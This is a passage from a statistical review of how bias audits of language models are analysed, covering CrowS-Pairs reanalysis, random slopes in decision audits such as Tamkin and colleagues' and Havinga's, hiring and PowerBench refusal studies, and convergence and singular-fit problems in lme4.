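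RoBERTa-large had a wider gap for conscientiousness in common sentences, but its R² was no higher there. R² averaged 0.051 in the four lowest pseudo-perplexity bins, compared with 0.059 for the full set.

Retraining reduced the measured bias in both BERT and RoBERTa-large. Bartl and colleagues briefly trained BERT on Wikipedia passages in which they had swapped the gender of the people. The bias score went from 0.40 to −0.13 for evenly split jobs, from 0.99 to 0.08 for men's jobs and from −1.18 to −0.50 for women's jobs. In the first two groups, almost all the change came from higher scores for female words. Shrestha and colleagues did the same with RoBERTa-large, and its trait scores shrank by 56% to 98%. Both studies tested the retrained models on the same templates as before, so neither measured how far the bias shrank in other sentences.

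### CrowS-Pairs without the pairs

Shrestha and colleagues also applied their method to *CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020), a test that doesn't use templates. Crowdworkers wrote its 1,508 pairs of sentences. One sentence in each pair is more stereotypical than the other, and the two differ only in the group they mention, as in "Women don't know how to drive" and "Men don't know how to drive".

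The benchmark scores a sentence by hiding each word that both versions share, one at a time, and summing the log probabilities of those words. It leaves out the group word because a name like "John" can be more probable than "Shaniqua" simply by being more common. The benchmark reports the share of pairs in which the more stereotypical sentence scores higher, which would be 50% for a model with no preference.

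In the rerun with RoBERTa-large, the share was above 50% for all nine types of bias, including 64% of the 516 pairs about race. Yet the researchers concluded that the model has no bias of any of the nine types. They had fitted

sentence score ~ sentence type + (1 | length group)

where the type is stereotypical or not and the length group is short, medium or long. None of the nine differences was significant.

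This formula doesn't include which sentences are paired. Suppose three stereotypical sentences score −18.2, −41.0 and −29.5, and their partners score −18.7, −41.8 and −30.0. The stereotypical sentence scores higher in every pair, by 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5. But if an analysis ignores the pairs, the average difference of 0.6 looks like noise, because each set of scores has a standard deviation of more than 11.

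Sentences vary this much because some topics and wordings are far more predictable than others, and sorting sentences into three length groups accounts for only a little of that variation. For race, the estimated difference was 0.59. Leaving the weights aside, for that result not to be significant, the unexplained standard deviation would have to be at least 4.8, about eight times the difference.

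The natural random effect here is the pair:

sentence score ~ sentence type + (1 | pair)

A random intercept for each pair removes everything its two sentences have in common, as a paired t-test does. Random intercepts made little difference to the standard error in the template tests, but they could change it greatly in CrowS-Pairs, where most of the variation is probably between pairs. The model doesn't need a random slope as well, because each pair has only one sentence of each type, so any variation in the gap from pair to pair is already in the error term.

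The paper doesn't include the sentence scores, but the published shares are enough for a sign test, which calculates how often a fair coin would give a result at least this lopsided. For race, 64.15% of 516 is 331 pairs. A coin would give 258 on average, with a standard deviation of √516/2 = 11.4. The observed 331 is 6.4 standard deviations higher, and the probability of a coin giving a result that extreme in either direction is less than one in a billion.

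| Type of bias | Pairs | Favour the stereotype | Difference in the random-intercept model | p-value, sign test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race or colour | 516 | 331 (64%) | 0.59 | below 0.001 |
| Gender | 262 | 154 (59%) | 0.11 | 0.005 |
| Socioeconomic status | 172 | 115 (67%) | 0.66 | below 0.001 |
| Nationality | 159 | 106 (67%) | 1.14 | below 0.001 |
| Religion | 105 | 77 (73%) | 1.04 | below 0.001 |
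| Age | 87 | 63 (72%) | 1.23 | below 0.001 |
| Sexual orientation | 84 | 54 (64%) | 0.88 | 0.01 |
| Physical appearance | 63 | 46 (73%) | 1.34 | below 0.001 |
| Disability | 60 | 42 (70%) | 1.41 | 0.003 |

All nine are significant at the 5% level, the opposite of the published conclusion. After correcting for nine tests, sexual orientation would no longer be significant and gender would be borderline. The p-values are probably somewhat too low because the same crowdworker could write several pairs and many pairs concern the same group. A fuller model would also include random effects for writers and groups.

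Shrestha and colleagues object that the share of pairs counts tiny differences as much as large ones, and the sign test has the same weakness. *Robust Evaluation Measures for Evaluating Social Biases in Masked Language Models* (Liu, 2024) gives an example in which half of the pairs slightly favour the stereotype and half strongly oppose it, so the share is 50% and the model looks unbiased.

That can't explain the result here, because the average differences in the table are all positive too. Nangia and colleagues also found that the difference between RoBERTa-large's scores for the two sentences tended to be larger when the stereotypical one scored higher.

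Liu proposes fitting one normal distribution to the stereotypical sentences and another to the rest, then comparing the two. RoBERTa-large is the most biased of three models on CrowS-Pairs by this measure too, at 63.9, where 50 means no bias. But this measure doesn't use the pairs either. It also divides the larger of two divergences by their sum, and the two divergences are identical when the normal distributions have equal spreads, so the score is then 50 however far apart the averages are.

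A more serious doubt concerns the test sentences. *In-Depth Look at Word Filling Societal Bias Measures* (Pikuliak, Beňová and Bachratý, 2023) cites a review by Blodgett and colleagues that found only 3% of the CrowS-Pairs samples admissible. The paper also shows why such tests need a control. On the gender questions of StereoSet, a similar benchmark, RoBERTa-base preferred the stereotypical word 71% of the time. It still preferred the same word 64% of the time when the gender in the sentence was swapped so that the stereotype no longer applied.

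CrowS-Pairs includes a partial control, a set of 218 pairs in which the sentence about the disadvantaged group contradicts a stereotype instead of expressing one. If RoBERTa-large preferred sentences about disadvantaged groups regardless of whether they expressed a stereotype, it would prefer them equally often in both kinds of pair. In the original study, it preferred the sentence about the disadvantaged group in 66.3% of the pairs where that sentence expresses a stereotype and 48.6% of those where it contradicts one. This difference therefore seems to matter, although the two sets of pairs also differ in topic and wording.

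*Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) tests newer models differently, by putting both sentences into one prompt and asking whether the first is more stereotypical than the second. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20B gave the stereotypical sentence an average probability of 0.82, and six other models were between 0.53 and 0.70. A model can score high by answering the question correctly, but the audit treats a high score as a preference for stereotypes. An unbiased model that recognizes every stereotype would score 1, so these figures aren't comparable with RoBERTa-large's 64%.

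The answers can also depend on which sentence comes first. With its reasoning switched off, one model averaged 0.65 overall (95% interval 0.63 to 0.66), but it averaged 0.35 when the stereotypical sentence came first and 0.94 when it came second.

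## Random slopes in audits of language models' decisions

Shrestha and colleagues assumed that the gender gap is the same in every template. Some audits of decisions drop this assumption. The templates in these audits are whole questions, such as whether a bank should approve a loan, and a language model could easily favour women in some and men in others.

When Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested Claude 2 in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, they let the gap between demographic groups vary from question to question. Other researchers have since reused their questions, including in an October 2026 test of six decision models.

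### Seventy decisions and 9,450 prompts

Tamkin and colleagues had a language model help write 70 yes-or-no questions. Each describes a person who might get something, such as a kidney transplant, a scholarship or a visa, and has slots for the person's age, gender and race. The researchers always intended "yes" to be the good outcome for the person. They filled the slots with nine ages from 20 to 100, three genders (male, female and non-binary) and five races, which makes 135 versions of each question, or 9,450 prompts in total.

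The score for a prompt is the log-odds of "yes":

ln( P(yes) / P(no) )

Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a 50% chance of "yes" (log-odds of 0) to 73%, but a 90% chance only to 96%. The same gap in log-odds therefore means fewer percentage points when a model answers "yes" for nearly everyone.

In lme4's notation, a model of this kind is

log-odds ~ gender + race + age + (gender + race + age | decision)

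The term in brackets gives each decision its own intercept and its own gaps by gender, race and age. The reference person is a 60-year-old white man.

The discrimination score for a group is its fixed-effect coefficient. For women, it is the log-odds of "yes" for a woman minus the log-odds for a man of the same age and race, averaged over decisions. A positive score means the model favours the group. Claude 2 had positive scores for women and non-binary people.

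### Why a simple average gives the same result

Tamkin and colleagues also measured discrimination without a mixed-effects model. For each decision, they subtracted the average score for men from the average score for women. The mean of the 70 differences was the discrimination score, and their standard deviation divided by √70 was its standard error. They reported that the estimates and error bars were very similar to those from the mixed-effects model.

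The balanced design predicts this. Each decision has 45 prompts about women and 45 about men, with the same ages and races on both sides. Whatever makes a decision easy or hard to approve cancels in the subtraction, which leaves

decision's gap = average gap + decision's change to the gap + noise

The mixed-effects model estimates the average gap as a weighted mean of these 70 gaps. With equal numbers of prompts, the weights are equal, so the estimate is the plain mean. The standard errors match because the spread of the 70 gaps already includes both the slope variance and the noise.

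The analyst needs to average within each decision first, because a t-test on all the separate scores would give the same gap but treat the 45 versions of one question as independent.

The mixed-effects model becomes more useful when the data are unbalanced, for instance because a language model refuses to answer some prompts. It can also model a gap that varies by two factors at once, such as topic and wording.

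### Six decision models in 2026

In *When the Top Answer Decides*, Havinga (2026) gave six decision models the same 9,450 prompts. One was Jev 1.14, which also featured in Wongso and colleagues' ratings of places. Companies sell or give away these models for tasks such as sorting and approving requests, and Havinga found no measurements of bias in their documentation.

The main analysis used the 70 per-decision gaps, and a mixed-effects model with random gender slopes served as a check. The two sets of estimates agreed to the third decimal place. The table gives the mixed-effects estimates in log-odds, with 95% intervals. The last column, which is not from the paper, shows roughly how much the gap differs between decisions. It is the standard error implied by each interval for women, multiplied by √70.

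| Decision model | Women minus men | Non-binary people minus men | Standard deviation of the women–men gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | 0.050 (0.036 to 0.064) | 0.046 (0.017 to 0.075) | 0.06 |
| pplx-decider | 0.080 (0.041 to 0.120) | 0.210 (0.143 to 0.278) | 0.17 |
| clef-flash | 0.097 (0.055 to 0.139) | 0.145 (0.060 to 0.231) | 0.18 |
| granite-switch | 0.082 (0.054 to 0.109) | 0.126 (0.077 to 0.175) | 0.12 |
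| Kev | 0.058 (0.038 to 0.078) | 0.060 (0.026 to 0.093) | 0.09 |
| d1 | 0.018 (0.000 to 0.036) | 0.024 (−0.008 to 0.056) | 0.08 |

Five of the six models significantly favour women over men, and the same five favour non-binary people over men. The two methods also give similar estimates of uncertainty. Havinga tested the per-decision gaps by randomly flipping their signs 20,000 times and counting how often the resulting average was as large as the real one. For d1, this gave p-values of 0.057 for women and 0.149 for non-binary people, while the mixed-effects intervals imply about 0.05 and 0.14.

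The last column shows that the gap varies a lot across decisions. In pplx-decider and clef-flash, its standard deviation is about twice its mean. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, roughly 30% of decisions would favour men in these two models. The true share is probably lower, because some of this spread is noise from using only 45 pairs per decision.

The effects are small. A gap of 0.10 raises a 50% chance of "yes" to 52.5%. Replacing a man with a woman changed the more likely answer in 34 to 110 of the 3,150 pairs, depending on the model. Some of these changes are random for Jev, which answered 135 of the 9,450 prompts differently when they were all sent again unchanged. The other five models repeat their answers exactly.

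### What the slopes changed

Havinga doesn't report a fit with random intercepts only, but the published results for age are enough to estimate what such a fit would give. Age has no random slope in this model, so its standard error depends only on the residual standard deviation σ and the spread of the ages. Across 9,450 prompts, with ages from 20 to 100 measured in decades, the standard error is σ/251.

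For clef-flash, the effect of age is −0.022 per decade, with an interval from −0.025 to −0.020. This implies a standard error of about 0.0013 and a σ of about 0.32. With random intercepts only, the standard error of the gap between women and men would be

0.32 × √(2/3,150) ≈ 0.008

The published standard error with random slopes is about 0.021, so the slopes made the interval between two and three times as wide, allowing for rounding in the published figures.

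For d1, the random slopes also changed whether the gap was significant. By the same calculation, the gap's standard error without slopes would have been 0.004 or less, so the gap of 0.018 would have been more than four standard errors from zero. With random intercepts only, Havinga would have found that all six models significantly favour women.

The effect is smaller than in the invented example with six templates, where random slopes made the standard error six times as large. Seventy decisions are also enough to estimate the slope variance fairly well, so the multiplier for a 95% interval is 1.99, close to the usual 1.96.

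Havinga gave random slopes only to gender, whereas Tamkin and colleagues gave them to age and race too, so Havinga's intervals for age and race are still too narrow for claims about decisions in general. Age surely matters more for some decisions than for others. In granite-switch, the effect of age is −0.040 per decade, with an interval from −0.042 to −0.037. If the effect varied between decisions with a standard deviation of 0.04, the interval would run from about −0.050 to −0.030, and the bias against older people would remain significant. Kev's effect is only −0.004, and its interval would include zero even with a standard deviation of 0.02.

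### Random slopes that look like random intercepts

A formula without a variable before the bar can still include random slopes. Havinga used such a formula in a second experiment, in which the same six language models rated from 1 to 7 how acceptable it would be to insult, harass, abuse or torture a man or a woman to prevent a catastrophe. There were five stakes, such as a nuclear apocalypse or a kidnapped child, and ten wordings.

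Havinga first subtracted each rating for a woman from the matching rating for a man, then fitted a model equivalent to

difference ~ act + (1 | wording) + (1 | stake)

A wording that raises the ratings for men and women equally doesn't change the difference between them. The random intercept for wording in this formula therefore measures how much that difference varies between wordings. In a model of the separate ratings, the random slope would measure this variation. To tell which kind of variation a study has allowed for, readers need to check whether the outcome is a score or a difference between scores.

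All six models rated harming a man as more acceptable. For harassment, the gap ranged from 0.52 points in d1 to 1.99 in pplx-decider. Of the 24 intervals for the six models and four acts, 22 excluded zero. However, these intervals are based on only five stakes, and Havinga warns that intervals based on so few units are too narrow.

### Which population the result is about

The textbook chapter *Linear mixed models* notes that linguists usually want to generalize over a grouping, such as participants or sentences, and seldom over single observations. An audit can have several such groupings. Havinga analyzed each language model separately and treated the decisions as the sample, so the results apply to other decisions by those six models but not to other models.

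Two other audits from 2026 each analyzed several language models together. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) asked five chat models to rate job candidates for fictional Japanese companies. They converted 60 American résumés to a standard Japanese format and gave them male and female names from 12 pairs, all with the surname Sato. The models gave each candidate an overall score from 1 to 10.

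*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 24 chat models refuse requests for help with gaining power or taking it from others. The researchers wrote 576 requests of three types. In self-empowerment, the user gains power at nobody's expense. In disempowerment, someone else loses power and the user gains none. In power grabbing, the user takes power from someone else. Another 192 requests shift no power but touch on other things that models tend to refuse. The researchers also varied who was asking, for example by having the user say it was an AI agent.

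The audits differ in what they allow to change the gap:

| Audit and comparison | Random intercepts | Random slopes | Where the result should hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamkin and colleagues, demographic groups | Decision | Decision | Other decisions by Claude 2 |
| Havinga, women and men | Decision | Decision | Other decisions by the same model |
| Hoffstedde and colleagues, female and male names | Résumé, language model, name pair | None | The résumés, models and names in the study |
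| Martorell and colleagues, AI agent and human | Request, language model | Language model | Other models, given the same requests |
| Martorell and colleagues, types of request | Request, language model | Language model | Other models and other requests |

### Hiring in Japan

Hoffstedde and colleagues found that candidates with female names scored 0.162 points higher, with an interval from 0.121 to 0.203. This gap could vary across résumés, language models and name pairs, but the analysis includes only random intercepts for them.

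The study's own results show that the gap differs between language models. It reports an effect size for each model, the mean difference between female and male scores divided by the standard deviation of the differences. The effect size was 0.38 for GPT-4o, 0.34 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.31 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.15 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.07 for Llama 3.3 70B, where it was not significant.

If the five models are treated as a sample, a rough confidence interval can be calculated for their mean effect size. The effect sizes average 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.13, so the standard error is 0.06. With 4 degrees of freedom the multiplier is 2.78, and the interval runs from 0.09 to 0.42. The published interval for the pooled effect size, 0.18 to 0.26, is less than a quarter as wide.

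The preference for women remains, which matters because Hoffstedde and colleagues suggest that it is a general property of how developers now train language models. The data support an average preference among models like these five, though it could be very small or twice as large as reported. The five models, which come from large developers, are also not a random sample, and the calculation ignores any variation in the gap across résumés and names.

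Some of the variation between pairs of scores is random, rather than due to gender, names or résumés. In another part of the study, software replaced the candidate's name with a neutral marker, so that the "male" and "female" prompts were identical. The four models in this comparison gave the two prompts different scores 17% of the time, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. The differences had a standard deviation of 0.57, compared with about 0.74 when the names were visible. So around 60% of the variance in the original differences may be random variation between calls. Sending each prompt several times would reduce this random variation, but not the differences between language models.

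Hiding the names removed almost all of the gender gap. Telling the models to ignore name and gender did not change the gap significantly (−0.023 points, −0.068 to 0.021). The study used only one version of the evaluation prompt and one version of the instruction, so it can't show how much either result depends on wording.

### Refusals in PowerBench

The outcome in PowerBench is whether a model refuses, so Martorell and colleagues used logistic mixed-effects models. The one for AI agents is

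refuse ~ AI + (1 + AI || model) + (1 | prompt)

With the double bar, lme4 estimates the variances of the intercept and the slope without a correlation between them. The effect of an AI agent can vary by language model but not by request, because requests have only a random intercept.

An AI agent had about twice the odds of a refusal, with an odds ratio of 2.13 for power grabbing (interval 1.81 to 2.51). This interval accounts for the choice of language models but not for differences between requests in how strongly the models react to AI agents. Martorell and colleagues handle requests in a separate analysis, which repeatedly resamples the requests at random and recalculates the result. By this method, refusals of power grabs rose by 7.9 percentage points (interval 6.3 to 9.7). Each interval leaves out one source of uncertainty, but both are so far from no effect that accounting for both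 sources together would not change the conclusion.

The study's result about nationality is less secure. The models refused disempowerment requests less often when the target was on the side of the United States than when it was on the side of China. The odds ratio was 0.83 (0.73 to 0.95) with models as the sample, and 0.84 (0.76 to 0.93) with requests as the sample and more weight on widely used models. Adding the two variances on the log scale gives a standard error of about 0.085, which puts the effect of −0.19 at 2.2 standard errors from zero. The effect would then no longer be significant after the study's correction for four types of request. This standard error is pessimistic because the sum counts some noise twice. A mixed-effects model with random slopes for both requests and language models would test the result better.

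The comparison between types of request doesn't have this problem. The models refused 3.1% of self-empowerment requests, 14.5% of disempowerment requests and 23.6% of power grabs, and the refusal rates followed this order in all 24 models. Each request belongs to only one type, so, like "father" in a gender test, it can't show a gap between types and needs only a random intercept. The odds ratio for refusing power grabs versus disempowerment requests was 2.62, with a wide interval from 1.55 to 4.45 that allows for other models and other requests.

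PowerBench also reports an average gap that is close to zero but varies widely between models. Martorell and colleagues translated the requests into seven more languages. Averaged over models, the refusal rates for the eight languages differed by at most 5 percentage points within any type of request. But individual models refused much more often in some languages than in others. For disempowerment, the odds ratio between a model's most and least refused languages was on average twice what chance would produce. The most refused languages differed from model to model, so the gaps largely cancelled out in the average.

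Even if the fixed effect is near zero, so that language hardly matters on average over these models, it can still matter for someone who uses only one of them. A study should therefore report the standard deviation of the random slope, which measures how much the effect of language varies between models, alongside the average gap.

### When the prompts differ in more than the group

All of these methods assume that two versions of a prompt differ only in the group they mention. Christian and Mazor (2026) checked this for the 9,450 prompts of Tamkin and colleagues in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They sorted the prompts into 1,890 sets of five that had the same decision, age and gender but different races. Then they deleted the word for the race, corrected "a" and "an", and compared the texts. In 1,729 of the sets,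 or 91%, the five texts were still not identical.

The differences arose because a language model had filled in the slots instead of a simple program. Some are trivial, such as a missing space, but others could change a decision. In a question about military recruitment, the 60-year-old white woman is "elderly" while the 60-year-old Black woman is "young". A model that selects young recruits more often would seem to favour Black women over white women here, even if race had no effect on its decisions.

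Christian and Mazor don't give a figure for gender comparable to the 91%, but they found problems with gender too. The person's pronouns change partway through in 25% of the prompts about women and 22% of those about men, but only 0.3% of those about non-binary people. The unfinished phrase "a(n)" appears in 27% of the prompts about men, 33% of those about women and 47% of those about non-binary people.

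A random slope can deal with part of this. With flawed prompts, the gap in one decision is

average gap + decision's change to the gap + effect of other differences in wording + noise

Suppose that these other differences favour women by 0.03 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.10 between decisions. The random slope absorbs the variation, which raises the estimated slope variance and correctly widens the interval. But the average of 0.03 is added to the discrimination score, and nothing in the data distinguishes it from a preference for women. Adding more decisions with the same flaw would narrow the interval without removing this error.

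An error of that size would matter for Havinga's results, which used the published texts and showed gaps of 0.05 to 0.10. The real effect of the wording could be larger, smaller or in the opposite direction. The scores for non-binary people are the most doubtful, because their prompts differ most systematically from the others. The largest gender gap in that audit, 0.210 for pplx-decider, could partly result from tidier pronouns or clumsier articles.

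Some differences in wording affect only a few of the age and race combinations within a decision. These differences mostly end up in the error term, and averaging over 45 pairs reduces their effect. They have a larger effect on a comparison of two specific people, such as a 60-year-old white woman and a 60-year-old Black woman, because that comparison uses only one pair of texts per decision.

Christian and Mazor also found five questions that don't work. One asks whether a company should block someone's calls and another whether it should permanently suspend someone's account, so "no" is the good outcome for the person in both. If a model favoured women by the same amount in every decision, these two would show an equal gap in favour of men. The average over 70 decisions would then be (68 − 2)/70, or 94%, of the true gap. A random slope would treat the two reversed gaps as ordinary variation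 and widen the interval, but it would not correct the average. A third question gives the gender of a therapist but the race of the patient.

The remedy is to write each question once and have a program fill in the slots. Christian and Mazor did this for the other 65 questions, with two genders and four races, which makes 520 prompts. They dropped age because many combinations made no sense, such as a retired schoolteacher aged 20. They tested GPT-4.1 and a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Both still favoured Black people, and Qwen also favoured women. Flawed prompts therefore can't be the only reason audits find such preferences, although the other two audits that used these questions tested neither model.

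Their analysis is an ordinary regression with no random effects. It predicts each answer from the person's race and gender and from the model's answer to the same question without those details. This baseline accounts for some of the difference between easy and hard questions, but the answers with and without the details differed widely, by an average of 1.34 in log-odds for Qwen and 3.85 for GPT-4.1. Much of the variation between questions therefore stays in the error term, which makes the test less sensitive. Leaving out random slopes, however, makes the test overconfident.

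Because the design is balanced, an analyst can easily avoid both problems by calculating one gap for each of the 65 questions, as Tamkin and colleagues did for their 70.

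## Why these models are hard to fit, and what analysts do instead

Random slopes give a realistic margin of error only if the software can estimate how much the gap varies. Template tests make this hard because their thousands of sentences are built from only a handful of templates and words. The fit can go wrong with or without a warning. Analysts often respond by removing the slopes, which brings back the overly narrow intervals of the random-intercept model.

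### Too few templates or words

If the gaps in six templates have a standard deviation of 0.8 and come from a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the population's standard deviation runs from 0.50 to 1.96. For seven words with a standard deviation of 0.3, it runs from 0.19 to 0.66. With 70 decisions, as in the audit by Tamkin and colleagues, it would run only from 14% below the estimate to 20% above.

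The estimate can also be exactly zero even when the gap varies. In a balanced design, the software in effect takes the variance of the observed gaps and subtracts the variance expected from noise between sentences. If the observed gaps happen to be close together, the result is negative, and lme4 reports zero because a variance can't be negative. The table shows how often this would happen in the earlier invented example, where the gap has a standard deviation of 0.8 between templates and 0.3 between trait words.

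| Test | Template variance estimated as zero | Word variance estimated as zero |
|---|---|---|
| 94 sentences per gender in each cell | under 0.1% | 2% |
| 10 sentences per gender in each cell | 5% | 35% |
| Any number, if the gap never varies | 58% | 58% |

With 10 sentences per cell, a variance estimate of zero for the words is weak evidence that the words don't matter. A zero estimate for the templates is rarer but more serious, because the standard error falls from 0.39 to about 0.21. The bias score doesn't change, so the problem can't be detected from the score.

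A poor estimate of an intercept variance does little harm in a balanced test, because that variance isn't part of the standard error.

Studies that treat language models as the sample often have even fewer units. *Robust Estimation of Population-Level Effects in Repeated-Measures NLP Experimental Designs* (Benito-Santos, Ghajari and Fresno, 2025) compares English and Spanish versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT at detecting sexism in tweets. The paper rejects separate t-tests for each task because three pairs of models leave 2 degrees of freedom, so the tests would miss even large effects. It instead analyzes all the tasks in one mixed-effects model, which helps with comparisons between tasks. But the average gap between English and Spanish still depends on three pairs, so a 95% interval that generalizes to other architectures needs a multiplier of about 4.30 on the standard error in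 either analysis.

### Too many parameters

A random effect with several slopes has a variance for each effect and a correlation for each pair, or k(k + 1)/2 quantities for k effects. In the model for the audit by Tamkin and colleagues, each decision has eight effects: an intercept, two gender gaps, four race gaps and an effect of age. Fitting the model means estimating 8 variances and 28 correlations, 36 quantities in total, from 70 decisions. Havinga used slopes for gender only, which leaves three effects and at most six quantities.

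The number of these quantities grows quickly in larger designs. Frossard and Renaud (2020), in *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli*, counted them for experiments in which people respond to a set of words or pictures. With three factors of two levels each, the fullest model has 20 such quantities. With three levels per factor it has 90, and adding a two-level factor raises this to 342.

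A template test with two groups has only three quantities to estimate for the templates, which are the variance of their intercepts, the variance of their slopes, and the correlation between intercepts and slopes. The correlation is still hard to estimate. With six templates, it has to exceed 0.81 to differ significantly from zero. Analysts rarely need the correlation to estimate the bias score, though. In a balanced design with the groups coded as +½ and −½, the score's standard error doesn't depend on the correlation, so the analyst can leave it out.

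### Fits that don't converge

After lme4 stops searching for the best variances, it checks whether the fit is still improving noticeably in some direction. If it is, the search has not converged, and the estimates may be far from the best ones.

*Mixed Effects Models are Sometimes Terrible* tests whether a convergence warning means that the random effects don't exist, as many researchers assume. Every intercept and slope varied in its simulated data, so a failure to converge couldn't mean that the random effects were absent.

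| Simulated data | lme4 fits that failed to converge |
|---|---|
| Nearly balanced, continuous outcome | 0% |
| Nearly balanced, yes-or-no outcome | 7% |
| Unbalanced, continuous outcome | 14% |
| Unbalanced, yes-or-no outcome | 82% |

The unbalanced data also had more predictors, so imbalance isn't the only difference between the first two rows and the last two. But within the unbalanced data, fits converged more often when the data were closer to balanced. The 82% figure is lenient because the convergence test was five times looser than lme4's own. A crossed template test with log-ratio scores belongs in the first row, while an audit of yes-or-no answers with many refusals is closer to the last.

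In *Implicit causality in GPT-2*, Huynh, Lentz and van Miltenburg (2022) removed all three random slopes from their model after it failed to converge. They studied sentences such as "John scared Mary because", where English speakers tend to expect a reason about John. With other verbs, speakers tend to expect a reason about the object. The researchers combined 246 verbs, 14 pairs of nouns and both gender orders into 6,888 prompts, and measured whether GPT-2 gave a higher probability to a pronoun for the subject or for the object. The slopes they removed had let the effects of the verb's bias among human speakers, the subject's gender and the interaction of the two vary by noun pair.

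Smaller changes, such as removing the correlations or rescaling the variables, might have been enough for the model to converge. The random intercept and three random slopes required estimating four variances and six correlations from 14 noun pairs. Removing the correlations would have left only the four variances. Rescaling variables to similar ranges also often helps a model converge. The bias scores ran from −100 to 100, and the published coefficient of 0.003 per point suggests that the researchers didn't rescale them.

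The final model also has no random effect for verbs, although each verb occurs in 28 prompts. In the worst case, where all 14 prompts with the same verb and subject gender share the same error, the standard error of the interaction would be √14 (about 3.7) times as large. The published interaction is about seven standard errors from zero, so its significance would become borderline. The main effect of the verb's bias, about 30 standard errors from zero, would easily remain significant.

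### Singular fits

A model can converge and still have a singular fit, in which some combination of the random effects has an estimated variance of zero, even if each effect seems to vary. The lme4 output can show this as a variance of zero or a correlation of exactly 1 or −1. But Bates, Kliegl and colleagues (2015) warn in *Parsimonious Mixed Models* that with three or more random effects per item, a fit can be singular without any such value in the output.

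They found an example in an experiment that Barr and colleagues had used to demonstrate a full model. Fifty-six people followed spoken instructions about 32 sets of objects under eight conditions. The model had 72 variances and correlations to estimate for its random effects. lme4 converged after 39,004 iterations, and the estimates looked normal. But a principal components analysis, which counts the independent directions in which the effects vary, found that four of the eight directions accounted for all the variation between people, and five accounted for all the variation between sets of objects.

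A singular fit doesn't prove that a slope is absent. In the simulated populations in *Mixed Effects Models are Sometimes Terrible*, all the effects varied and no two were perfectly correlated, yet over half of the converged linear fits and 98% of the converged logistic fits were singular.

If a variance is estimated as zero but its true value is larger, the interval is too narrow. Havinga reports that several fits had a variance component of zero and calls their intervals unreliable. Deleting the slope whose variance was estimated as zero gives the same interval but removes the warning.

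### Yes-or-no outcomes

A yes-or-no answer carries less information than a probability. Even a large change in the chance of "yes", such as from 60% to 90%, often produces the answer "yes" both times. Logistic models therefore need more data to estimate the same slopes.

Templates that always get the same answer are also a problem. If a chat model approves every applicant in a template, the log-odds of approval are infinite for both men and women, and the template gives almost no information about the gap in log-odds. Suppose the answers vary on only five of an audit's 33 questions, and on those five the chat model is right for 80% of men and 60% of women. The gap on those five questions is 0.98 in log-odds, and a logistic model would largely reflect them. Over all 33 questions, the gap is 3 percentage points. A reader who sees only the log-odds could easily overestimate how many answers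 depend on gender.

Some researchers avoid logistic models by treating right and wrong answers as the numbers 1 and 0 and fitting a linear model. In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave language models a user profile and then a test of emotional understanding, with questions such as how a man feels after an unexpected promotion. They created 81 profiles by combining three genders, three ages, three religions and three ethnic groups. Annotators removed questions whose answer might depend on the user, leaving 33. The researchers then fitted a linear mixed-effects model to the scored answers, with question as the random effect.

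The linear model is defensible in a balanced design because its coefficients are differences in the share of correct answers. Its standard errors are more doubtful. Fang and colleagues describe random slopes for the demographic variables, but in their emotional understanding results, all the coefficients listed for a given language model have the same standard error. A balanced random-intercept model would produce this pattern, so the slopes probably had zero variance or were missing from the fit.

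This could matter for the largest effect on that test. Mistral Large V2 was 6.1 percentage points less accurate for Muslim than for Christian profiles, with a standard error of 1.1. The same average could come from two questions that the model got right for every Christian profile and wrong for every Muslim profile, with no difference on the other 31. A standard error based on the spread of the 33 gaps would then be 4.2 points, and the effect would not be significant. Publishing the gap for each question would show whether the effect is widespread.

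The study also labels its intervals as 95% intervals, but they extend only about 1.3 standard errors on each side, which corresponds to 80%. Nine of the 22 effects listed for emotional understanding have p-values above 0.05, even though their intervals exclude zero.

When a language model provides probabilities, analysts can fit a linear model to the log-odds, as Tamkin and colleagues did. They only need to limit extreme values, because a probability of exactly 0 or 1 has infinite log-odds. Jev rounds probabilities to steps of 0.01, so Havinga limited them to between 0.005 and 0.995.

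### Repeated answers

Sending a prompt several times helps only if the answer can change. The five open decision models in Havinga's audit give the same answer to a prompt every time, so a second run would add no information. If an analyst entered ten identical copies of each score in the invented example as separate data, the standard error would fall from 0.057 to 0.018 in the random-intercept model but would barely change in a model with random slopes.

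A random effect for each prompt doesn't work when the repeated answers are exact copies. All the variation would lie between prompts, so the error variance would be zero. lme4 would then fail because it measures every other variance relative to the error variance. The analyst should instead keep one copy of each answer. If the answers do vary, averaging the repeats for each prompt is simplest.

### Which slopes to keep

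Barr and colleagues recommend the maximal model, which includes every random slope the design allows, along with the correlations. The analyst simplifies it only if it doesn't converge. They based this recommendation on simulated experiments with 24 people and 12 or 24 items, in which models without the necessary slopes gave too many false positives.

Frossard and Renaud showed how serious this can be by simulating experiments with 18 participants, 18 or 36 stimuli, and three factors with three levels each. One effect they tested was the interaction between a feature of the participants and a condition that every participant goes through, which in template tests corresponds to a difference in the gender gap between direct and indirect templates. With only random intercepts, this interaction was significant in 70% to 82% of datasets in which it didn't exist, compared with 5% to 7% with the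 maximal model.

Frossard and Renaud also describe a 2015 study in which researchers linked women's hormone levels to their preferences for make-up. The researchers later retracted the study solely because they had used random intercepts where the data needed a fuller model, an error that seriously changed the significance of the main result.

Bates and colleagues object that the maximal model is often too complex for the data to support. In their reanalysis of the experiment with 56 people, they first removed the correlations, then removed the variances that didn't significantly improve the fit, and finally tested whether to restore any correlations. Three variances and one correlation remained out of 72 quantities. The conclusions about the experimental conditions did not change, either here or in three other experiments from the paper by Barr and colleagues. Bates and colleagues add that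 the simulations in that paper used unusually large effects and correlations between random effects of up to 0.8 in either direction, which they consider unrealistic.

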